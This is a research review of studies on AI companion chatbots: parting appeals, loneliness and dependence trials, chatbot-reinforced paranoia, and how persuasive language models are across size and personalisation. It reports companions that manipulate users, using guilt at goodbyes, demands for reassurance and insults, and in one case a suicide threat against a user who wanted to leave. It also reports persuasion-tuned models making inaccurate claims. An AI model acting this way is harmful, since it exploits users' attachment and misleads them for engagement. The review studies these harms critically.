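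This kind of analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could measure feelings only by asking participants at the end. Someone who had stayed for four minutes might assume she had been curious because she had stayed.

The rating scales also left out politeness, which seems to have mattered. When the researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, they judged that 43% of people had answered politely, and 75% had said again that they were leaving. Among those who had received the guilt appeal, 54% were polite, 21% pushed back and only 2% showed curiosity. One wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another, after several more pleas, assured Jessie that she had been more than enough. Polite second goodbyes would explain much of the guilt appeal's extra 0.7 messages, even if nobody felt guilty.

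In another experiment, with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared the hook with a neutral reply after five or 15 minutes of chat, and it worked equally well at both lengths. People who got the hook were more curious, at about 68 on a 100-point scale against 50 to 52, but didn't enjoy the prospect of carrying on any more than the others did. The researchers treat this as a sign of manipulation, because people stayed without getting more pleasure from it. That is reasonable but not decisive, since they didn't enjoy it any less, and whether the hook tricked them depends more on whether Jessie had anything worth saying.

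In an abstract for a talk in April 2026, De Freitas and colleagues add that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate. If that holds outside the laboratory, a user who has fallen for a few empty promises should become harder to keep talking.

### What the appeals cost a company

A company might regret using guilt, judging by the ratings of 1,137 readers who each saw a single exchange from an invented app called Companiona. The guilt appeal raised their average rating for intention to quit from 46 to 70, for intention to criticise the app to others from 35 to 62, and for the belief that the company deserved to be sued from 17 to 31. The restraint appeal drew slightly worse ratings than guilt on every measure. The curiosity hook made no reliable difference to any of them.

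These numbers don't predict cancellations, because the readers had never used Companiona and rated their intention to quit at 46 even when it answered a goodbye with "Okay. That's all for now". But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it agrees with Chai's finding that the version of its app with the longest conversations was not the one that brought the most people back.

De Freitas is most worried about the hook, because it works best and does the company the least harm. In the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), he says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own results are a little more reassuring, because the readers rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, although they didn't hold it against the company.

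The hook kept people talking longest in the experiment, but it was only the fourth most common tactic in the audit. The two most common, guilt and the complaint about leaving too soon, were the least effective in the experiment. This is some evidence that nobody had tuned these lines for engagement, and that many came from romantic fiction or from instructions to be affectionate. The evidence isn't strong, because a company may have tuned the lines badly, or its regular users may respond to guilt more than strangers do.

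### Guilt after months together

The experiments didn't test that last possibility, which is their biggest gap. The participants were paid strangers who had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had to leave. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to have little effect under these conditions, since people usually feel guilty towards someone they are close to. The finding that guilt explained nothing therefore applies to first meetings, and doesn't show that guilt wouldn't work on Ines.

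*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) gives a reason to think guilt would keep users talking. Psychologists distinguish attachment, which makes people seek comfort from someone, from caregiving, which makes them want to comfort someone in distress. A companion that sounds hurt at a goodbye appeals to both motives, because a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and walks away from somebody who seems to need them. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture" and predicts that guilt appeals will keep people talking longer the more attached they are. He proposes testing this by first strengthening the attachment, for example through repeated conversations or mutual confidences.

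This is still a prediction. The comparison of five and 15 minutes isn't evidence for or against it, because the researchers tested only the hook and ten minutes is a trivial difference next to several months. No other group seems to have published a replication of the experiments, and De Freitas was still citing the original study as a preprint in June 2026.

### Sixteen people in love with a chatbot

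The only evidence on long relationships comes from users' accounts. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. All but one were aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, most by filling in a diary of important moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Some had used Replika, Character.AI or Maoxiang, while others had fallen in love with general assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude.

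Several users described companions that seemed to need looking after. One man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. A woman who used Maoxiang said that her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and that he wasn't convinced however often she swore she did. She said his messages might be the platform nudging her to chat, but she still felt that he might need company more than she did.

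Neither of them was leaving at the time, so an audit of goodbyes may miss appeals like these. A companion that expresses such fears in everyday conversation has less need to plead when the user logs off. Constant questions can also keep users talking, without making them feel guilty. One participant said that her Replika asked something else every time she wrote. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), where simulated users talked to paid Replika accounts, curiosity was the most common emotion in Replika's replies. The researchers think this draws users out and keeps them engaged, but they didn't test it.

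Two of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees faced appeals to stay when they tried to leave their chatbots for good. The Replika user had decided to delete the app after her exams, but the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". She eventually ended the relationship. The other woman's Character.AI companion had started to insult her and tell her what to wear. When she wanted to break up, it said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another such relationship. Another user had based the companion on a character with a mental illness from a novel that the woman hadn't read.

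These stories fit the prediction that guilt grows stronger with attachment, and the Replika user's doubts are close to what De Freitas describes. But without a comparison group, the stories can't show how long an appeal delayed anyone. The most extreme appeal in the study was a threat of suicide, and that relationship still ended.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper on the same people, reports that 13 of the 16 had quarrelled with their companions. Seven broke up with them, and five of those later went back, one after about a year. The reasons they gave were mainly loneliness and having no one else to share their day with, so their return doesn't prove that the appeals work.

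The same paper describes a woman who was angry with her companion, told him she was going to bed and said goodnight. He answered "Goodnight", which upset her more because she had wanted him to notice that something was wrong. A rule that companions must always let people go without protest would disappoint some users in moments like this, but it would probably still be better than the alternatives.

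### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that they act in the product's interest instead of their own. Examples outside chatbots include discount buttons that make shoppers feel guilty for refusing and cartoon characters that urge children to tap on something. In the companion chatbots, Chen and Hiniker found false claims to be real, declarations of need, unwanted sexual advances and arguments the chatbot started for no reason.

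The term is useful because it describes what parting appeals share with behaviour in the middle of a conversation. A count of pleas at goodbye would leave out the companion's repeated demands for declarations of love. The term also fits well with the idea that manipulation plays on a weakness, although wanting to look after a partner is hardly a weakness.

The definition is harder to apply, because a tester would have to show that the user's action served the product against the user's own interests, and the interviews often don't settle this. ChatGPT told the student to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that evening. Chen and Hiniker list this as coaxing, but ChatGPT didn't try to stop him from going to school, and a caring partner might say the same thing.

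They also write that the companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users", which goes further than their evidence. They studied what the chatbots wrote and how people felt about it, and didn't examine any company's instructions, training or internal tests. Some of the behaviour came from general-purpose assistants that users had themselves coaxed into a romance. The sample was small, a few participants had already written publicly about their relationships, and the interviewers asked everyone about conflicts. So the study is good evidence that companions behave in these ways in long relationships, but it gives very little indication of how often.

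### From a longer chat to a sale

None of these studies measured whether a parting appeal leads anyone to buy something. In the experiments, the researchers paid the participants. The audit recorded Replika's replies to 200 goodbyes but not whether a user who stayed would have been offered an upgrade, so it doesn't strengthen the complaint about how Replika sells subscriptions.

The closest thing to evidence is one person's account in Chen and Hiniker. A woman who used the app BIMOBIMO said that her AI boyfriend got angry and blocked her when they quarrelled, and that it took some work to make up with him. During an argument she used up her free daily messages very quickly, "and then you have to pay for more".

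A quarrel with a companion could plausibly lead a user to pay, whether or not anyone planned it and even if the companion never mentions money. Parting appeals seem less likely to produce sales. If the free allowance were 50 messages, a guilt appeal that added 0.7 of a message would seldom use it up, but a quarrel could do so in an evening. The woman would then reach the paywall while trying to make up with her companion, when closing the app would feel like leaving the quarrel unresolved.

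## What months of companion use do to people

A longer chat at bedtime does little harm, but critics of companion apps worry that months of use could leave people lonelier, unable to stop or convinced of things that aren't true. Sceptics doubt that this happens to many people, and they can point to users who report benefits, such as the students surveyed about Replika. Randomised trials are the best way to find out, because chance decides who talks to the chatbot and the groups should otherwise be alike.

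### Trials of two to four weeks

The most encouraging results come from the shortest studies. Moen (2026) reports that in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a single session with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Moen's overview, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, appears on an app company's website.

Other researchers have looked for longer-lasting effects. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues ran a trial with new university students, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and MIT. The largest trial, reported in *Neural steering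 vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), used steering to make an open-weight model warmer or colder.

| Chatbot | Participants | Length | What the groups did | Loneliness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive "AI friend" | 296 students | 2 weeks | Texted a random fellow student, chatted with the AI or wrote one sentence in a journal each day | About 9% lower after texting a student. The AI did no better than the journal. |
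| Replika | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Chatted with Replika or played word games for at least 10 minutes a day | No significant difference |
| ChatGPT | 981 people | 4 weeks | Used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, for personal, non-personal or open-ended chats | No significant difference |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Talked for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday to a version that sought a relationship or one that avoided it | Social health 0.04 standard deviations better with the warmer versions, which could be chance |

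The 9% figure comes from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. "Social health" in the last row combines loneliness with how connected people feel to family and friends. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores usually differ, so 0.04 of one is tiny.

The Replika trial is the most direct test of the app at the centre of the complaints, but only 155 people finished it. With about 78 in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one. The researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which probably kept these relationships shallower than the one Ines has with Theo. After one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group (1.95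 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). By the end of the third week, the difference had disappeared.

Everyone in the ChatGPT trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could show whether an engaging voice or personal topics made a difference, but not whether people would have been better off without the chatbot. Fang and colleagues reported in one version of their abstract that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness, and in another that the assigned conditions had no significant effects.

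Kirk and colleagues had enough participants to rule out all but small average effects of warmth. The true difference in social health probably lies between 0.02 standard deviations worse and 0.10 better. But they too compared one chatbot with another. People who talked about their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To see whether the emotional conversations did harm or only lacked a benefit that the political ones had, the researchers compared both groups with people who had chatted only once. The emotional group did about as well as those people and the political group did slightly better, so a missed benefit seems more likely. This is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial, because people weren't randomly assigned to chat once or for a month.

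These results would be consistent with the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues if the relief is short-lived. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions lifted people's mood more than the colder ones during a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100. The lift shrank from session to session and did not show up in the health measures at the end.

The student trial is the clearest evidence on what a companion chatbot should replace. A new student's alternative to the chatbot was another new student, who was probably also looking for friends. Someone who works nights and lives alone may have no such alternative, so the journal is the fairer comparison for them, but the chatbot did no better than the journal either.

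### Why heavy users are lonelier

Surveys often report worse results for companion chatbots than the trials do. A Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users found poor well-being among those who had few friends and used chatbots as companions, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports a correlation of −0.47 between chatting mainly for companionship and well-being. Users who confided more in their companions also had lower well-being. Confiding in people usually has the opposite effect, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*.

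Such a pattern can arise even if companions have no effect on anyone. If 40 out of 100 lonely people chat with a companion every day, but only 10 out of 100 other people do, then 80% of the daily users are lonely, compared with 40% of everyone else, even though the companion made no one lonelier. Confiding may work the same way, since people have more to confide when their lives are going badly. Something else may also cause both the loneliness and the companion use. Ines's divorce, for example, could have made her lonely and left her with free evenings.

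The same problem affects the most quoted result of the ChatGPT trial, that people who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned only the voice and the topic, and participants decided how long to chat.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, which let them check whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. When people used social chatbots more, they later felt more emotionally isolated, but this result rests on a single survey question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, while chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

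Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Even a year of data can't rule out a third factor that affects both chatbot use and loneliness. For example, a break-up in March could increase both chatbot use in April and loneliness in June. Their study still makes it unlikely that harm from companions explains all of the link between companion use and loneliness in surveys, since some of it evidently comes from lonely people seeking out companions.

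Averages may also hide differences between users. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but that neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were among the factors that mattered.

### Lost time and money

The public evidence on how much time people lose to companion chatbots is mostly anecdotal, even though lost time is easier to measure than loneliness. *週89時間利用も……「AIキャラチャット」依存の10代たち 「やめたい」と思っても抜け出せないワケ* (山下, 2026) describes a study of teenagers who wrote on Reddit about relying too much on AI characters. Use reached 89 hours a week, or nearly 13 hours a day, and some teenagers wanted to stop but couldn't. Like the app reviews of Replika, these accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

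A teenager loses more when an hour with a companion replaces sleep or time with friends than when it replaces watching videos. Some adolescents may be replacing friends. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one American state, and two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. The survey recorded preferences rather than behavior, and some of those children may have had few friends to begin with. The trials of Replika and the steered model enrolled only adults, so they can't show whether companions replace teenagers' friends.

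There is even less evidence on how companion use affects spending. *Loneliness to consumption intention* examines how emotional bonding and escapism might connect loneliness with a willingness to spend in companion apps, but not how much people actually spend. The trials don't show this either, because the researchers paid the participants. A company could find out from its own records by checking whether users spend more as they become more attached, and whether they later ask for refunds.

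### Liking it less and wanting it more

The evidence for dependence is stronger, because Kirk and colleagues measured signs of it in a randomised trial. They built five versions of the same model, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, expressed simulated emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences and confided in the user.

At first, people found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had grown tired of the warm versions and had come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. The warmer versions still produced more attachment. Their users felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future, each by about six points. Over the month, the sadness grew while the feeling of being understood declined.

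The researchers borrow the distinction between liking something and wanting it from the study of addiction. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, which the paper describes as signals of "dependency formation". About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When the warm version also talked about personal matters, as a companion does, it was one more for every 11.

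That is a real effect of the chatbot's design, but "dependency" is a strong word for it. The participants' sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and people can be sad about losing something without being dependent on it. None of them had to give anything up to keep chatting. The effects were largest with a moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest, which put some people off. A company that made its companion as warm as possible might therefore get less attachment than one that made it moderately warm. Training on users' first impressions would still favour a fairly warm companion, because people like it more at first than they do after a month.

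A trial of Replika by Guingrich and Graziano had a more reassuring result. De Freitas notes that four weeks after the trial, people who had played word games were more likely to still be playing them than people who had chatted with Replika were to still be chatting with it. However, most of these people had not been looking for a companion, so we can infer little from the result about the minority who fall in love with one.

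Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed whether people's bonds with chatbots qualify as attachment or behavioural addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the standards they used. Attachment in the strict sense has four parts: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws confidence from them to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. A habit is a behavioural addiction only if the person loses control of it, it crowds out the rest of their life, or it continues despite real harm. Seeking reassurance from a chatbot every night meets neither standard by itself.

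The reviewers examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that none established true attachment or a distinct addiction. They interpreted the studies without pooling the numbers, and they don't claim to have found every relevant one. The records of their first database search were lost, so they rechecked each source.

Kirk and colleagues' results don't rule out harm. They measured sadness at separation and a wish to talk problems over with the AI, which are perhaps two of the four parts of attachment, and people can be unhappy about the hours they spend on an app without having a diagnosis. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 334 Reddit entries by people who described themselves or others as addicted, and sorted them into escapist role-play, companionship and endless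 searching for knowledge. If these types are valid, banning chatbots from pleading with users to stay would do little for someone who is hooked on an unfinished story.

Attachment can also break suddenly. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study that followed 25 Replika users. Updates and glitches destroyed some users' trust in their companion, and these users grieved for it and ended the relationship. Their grief, like the grief when Luka removed erotic role-play, suggests a strong bond, but it doesn't show that the users would have been happier without one.

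### False beliefs that grow in conversation

The most alarming reports concern people who become paranoid or delusional during long exchanges with a chatbot. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Technological folie à deux*, named after a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Suppose Ines tells her chatbot, Theo, that her colleagues stopped talking when she came into the room, and that they must be plotting against her. Theo, trained to please, says that she is right to trust her instincts. She becomes surer and comes back with more evidence. Theo's next reply is based on the whole conversation, so it treats the plot as more or less established.

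A friend might eventually tell Ines that the colleagues were probably discussing lunch, but Theo may never say this, and if he did, she could start a new chat.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with more or less paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation had no human participants, and the same model wrote both sides of the dialogue under instructions about how to behave. Real users can also end the conversation or talk to someone else. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that a paranoid user will make a chatbot more paranoid than that a chatbot will do the same to a real user.

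Some human evidence supports the second half of the loop. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites research in which flattering chatbots made people more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to repair a quarrel. Kirk and colleagues found a smaller change in beliefs about AI itself. After a month with the warmer versions, people's agreement that AI is actually conscious rose by about five points out of 100, although most still didn't believe it. A single chat had no such effect.

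These changes are much less severe than psychosis. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* says that the most direct evidence on psychiatric outcomes comes from individual cases and conceptual papers. Two of the psychiatrists who wrote *Technological folie à deux* have seen similar patterns in patients at British clinics, but a case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone close to a psychotic episode may talk to a chatbot all night because the illness has already begun.

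*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers a paper from Northeastern University London and King's College London that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. The researchers, who drew on existing studies, also mention benefits such as short-term relief from loneliness. In the article's headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, which is a stronger claim than the link the researchers report.

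The trials don't contradict these reports. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial of 2,000 people would include about two such users, and their scores would barely change the average. At the same rate, a companion with tens of millions of users would seriously harm tens of thousands of them. Mercier's argument that people are generally hard to fool doesn't rule out these harms either, because some people with psychosis form firm beliefs on very little evidence.

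Users also include many people in crisis. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of the severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help. Many of them may get some comfort from it. But the evidence is weakest for this group, because researchers screen and monitor trial participants, and case reports begin after something has gone wrong.

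### The trial that is missing

None of these trials compared a manipulative companion with an otherwise identical one that didn't manipulate. Kirk and colleagues came closest, but they varied warmth rather than manipulation, and their warm and cold versions differed in many ways at once. To measure the effect of manipulation, researchers would have to compare a manipulative companion with an equally warm one that doesn't manipulate.

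A company whose app already sends users pleading messages could run this experiment without exposing anyone to more pressure than they get now. It would switch off the manipulative messages for a randomly chosen half of its users and change nothing about the model, the character, the memory or the price. When Ines said goodnight, the altered Theo would say that he had enjoyed the evening and hoped her shift went well. The company would also have to remove invented quarrels and demands for reassurance mid-conversation. People who didn't know which version they were reading should check that both were equally affectionate.

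Some new users should go on a waiting list instead, so that researchers could also compare using the companion with having none. The trial should last at least six months, preferably longer. Researchers would pay participants to answer surveys but never to chat, and would keep surveying those who deleted the app, because people might leave after being harmed or after making friends. Besides loneliness, they would measure sleep, time with other people, spending, failed attempts to use the app less, and unusual beliefs.

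With about 1,600 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If users of the altered version slept more and spent less without becoming lonelier, the manipulative messages would be the likely cause of the difference, as expected on the product view. If both versions left people worse off than the waiting list did, hours of use would be a better explanation. A difference that appeared only after several months would fit the growth view that influence builds up over time. If the groups ended up alike on every measure, the sceptics would have much the strongest case about ordinary users.

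Detecting rare harms would require a far bigger trial. Researchers would need roughly 23,500 people in each group to detect a rise from one severe case in 1,000 users to two. A large app has enough users for that, but nobody could ethically leave a suicidal person with a companion that might threaten to kill itself. Evidence about people in crisis will have to come from other kinds of research. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team studying court documents and simulated conversations to learn how unhealthy attachments develop. Simulations put no one at risk, but they can't show how a frightened person would respond to the same messages.

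## Does manipulative ability grow with model size and personal data?

The growth view holds that chatbots will become more influential. This could happen because models get larger, companies train them to persuade, apps learn more about each user, or people spend more time with them. A company can change any one of these factors without the others. Most of the evidence is about political opinions.

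### Larger models and single messages

In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 25,982 American adults how much they agreed with one of ten policy positions (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, 2025). Some of them first read a message of 150 to 250 words, written by a person or by one of 24 language models. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

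A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew by about 2.9 points with each tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). Going from one billion parameters to ten billion therefore adds as much as going from 100 billion to a trillion, though the second increase costs far more. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

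Larger models were more persuasive partly because small models sometimes failed at the basic task, writing messages that were garbled, strayed from the topic or didn't argue for the assigned side. Of the features the researchers measured, including length and emotional language, only success at this task significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. The largest models already had the top score, so they can't become more persuasive by improving at it.

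The forecast for larger models depends on the curve fitted to the results. If each tenfold increase in parameters kept adding the same gain, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be 5.8 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better and predicts a gain of only 1.25 points.

### Larger models in conversation

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. They had 19 models argue about 707 political issues in chats that lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, which can't answer objections. The table shows how many percentage points various changes added to a model's persuasive effect.

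| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training, all models | 1.59 |
| The same, for models with identical later training | 1.83 |
| The same, for models that companies had refined in their own ways | 0.32 (could be zero) |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
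| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

The first row allows a simple forecast:

added effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power / old computing power)

For a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as GPT-4.5, the logarithm is 2 and the added effect is about 3.2 points. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points, so this model would move them by about 13.7. Given the uncertainty in the slope alone, the gain could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.3 points.

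The formula already predicts the persuasiveness of existing models poorly. By the estimates the researchers used, xAI's Grok 3 took about 12 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, so it should have been 1.7 points more persuasive. It was 0.4 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 2.7 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between those dates, which probably didn't change its size, increased its persuasiveness by more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

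Newer models seem to be more persuasive. In the 2026 contests with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points. That is close to the forecast for a hundredfold increase, but the comparison is loose, because the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive, and the models always had instructions to provide information. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that recent models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of the four main models and Grok 4 the least. Their developers don't publish the models' sizes, so we can't tell whether size explains the ranking.

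### Training a model to persuade

In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier round, which made no clear difference. They also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. For each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Chai's companion app picked replies in a similar way, but its scoring model predicted engagement.

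Picking replies this way raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much computing power to train. The method added much less to commercial models, possibly because their replies to the same message varied less, so the software had little to choose from.

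This counts against the growth view of who could build a persuasive chatbot, because a small company with an open model and enough records of its users' reactions wouldn't need to wait for a bigger model. It also supports the product view, because somebody has to decide to train for persuasion.

The gains came largely from giving people more information during the conversation. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of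 its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. This makes the behaviour look less like calculated deception and more like the carelessness that Michael Klenk sees as the fault in manipulation, though the user may still end up believing something false.

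### What personal data adds

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in ten-minute debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these six facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person without the facts. Leaving out ties, this makes GPT-4 the more persuasive opponent in 1.81 / (1 + 1.81), or 64%, of cases, which is the paper's headline figure.

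That comparison combines the effect of having the data with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of the data. The odds were 49% higher with the data, but the margin of error ran from 3% lower to 128% higher. The paper originally called this difference significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion. The data may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to show it. Human opponents did no better with the six facts than without them.

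In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used personality instead of demographics. They asked ChatGPT to write, for example, one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". More extraverted people preferred the extraverted version. Matching also worked for openness to new experiences in several of the studies, but not for agreeableness. In one study, people one standard deviation more extraverted were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted advertisement, after adjusting for their answers to the other advertisements.

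That effect shrank in a stricter test, in which 320 people each saw only one version of an advertisement. They still rated a matching advertisement as more effective, but it made no clear difference to what they would pay for the phone. People can rate an advertisement more highly without wanting the product more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality, but these ratings likewise don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

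Several larger studies of opinions have found that personal data makes messages little or no more persuasive. Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave a model people's demographic details and found that the political messages it wrote for them were no more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they say this may be a lower bound on the effect, since they tried one model and one way of using the data. The later conversation experiments tried three ways, in which the models could be given a person's starting opinion, their written reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. The average gain was only 0.43 points, and no version gained as much as one point.

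Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compared personalised messages with different alternatives. Most of the studies by Matz and colleagues compared an advertisement matched to the recipient's personality with one written for a different personality. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which measured donations, also included a generic appeal. Mismatched appeals consistently did worse than generic ones, while matched appeals beat generic ones in only one of its two studies. Comparing matched with mismatched messages may therefore mostly measure the harm from mismatching. A companion app that misjudges its user could be less persuasive than if it had not personalised its messages.

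How much personal data helps also depends on the task. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it does in a long chat full of facts. In an ordinary conversation, even a model that starts with no data soon learns something about the user, because people explain what they think. The "impersonal" chatbots in the conversation experiments could respond to those explanations, so a profile had less to add.

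None of these trials gave a model the kind of personal knowledge a companion app may have after six months, such as that a user can't bear to let people down. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a few demographic facts give a chatbot great power over someone, but only weak evidence against the idea that months of personal disclosures could.

### More time together

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies of AI persuasion use a single, simplified encounter. Researchers have started to study repeated encounters. *Talk2AI* (2026), for example, is a public collection of conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults in four waves. But few experiments can yet separate the effect of time from other factors.

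*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot after each session and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness grew at about the same rate with all three versions, so getting used to the chatbot seems to have mattered more than the information it had about them.

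Personalisation had smaller effects, some of them unexpected. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the plain one. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. In later sessions, the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the memory version than with the plain one, although they didn't report opening up more. Memory may therefore help a companion chatbot collect more personal information. Akbulut and colleagues also cite the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which memory of earlier chats made people see the chatbot more as a friend but didn't make the chats more appealing or affect users' well-being.

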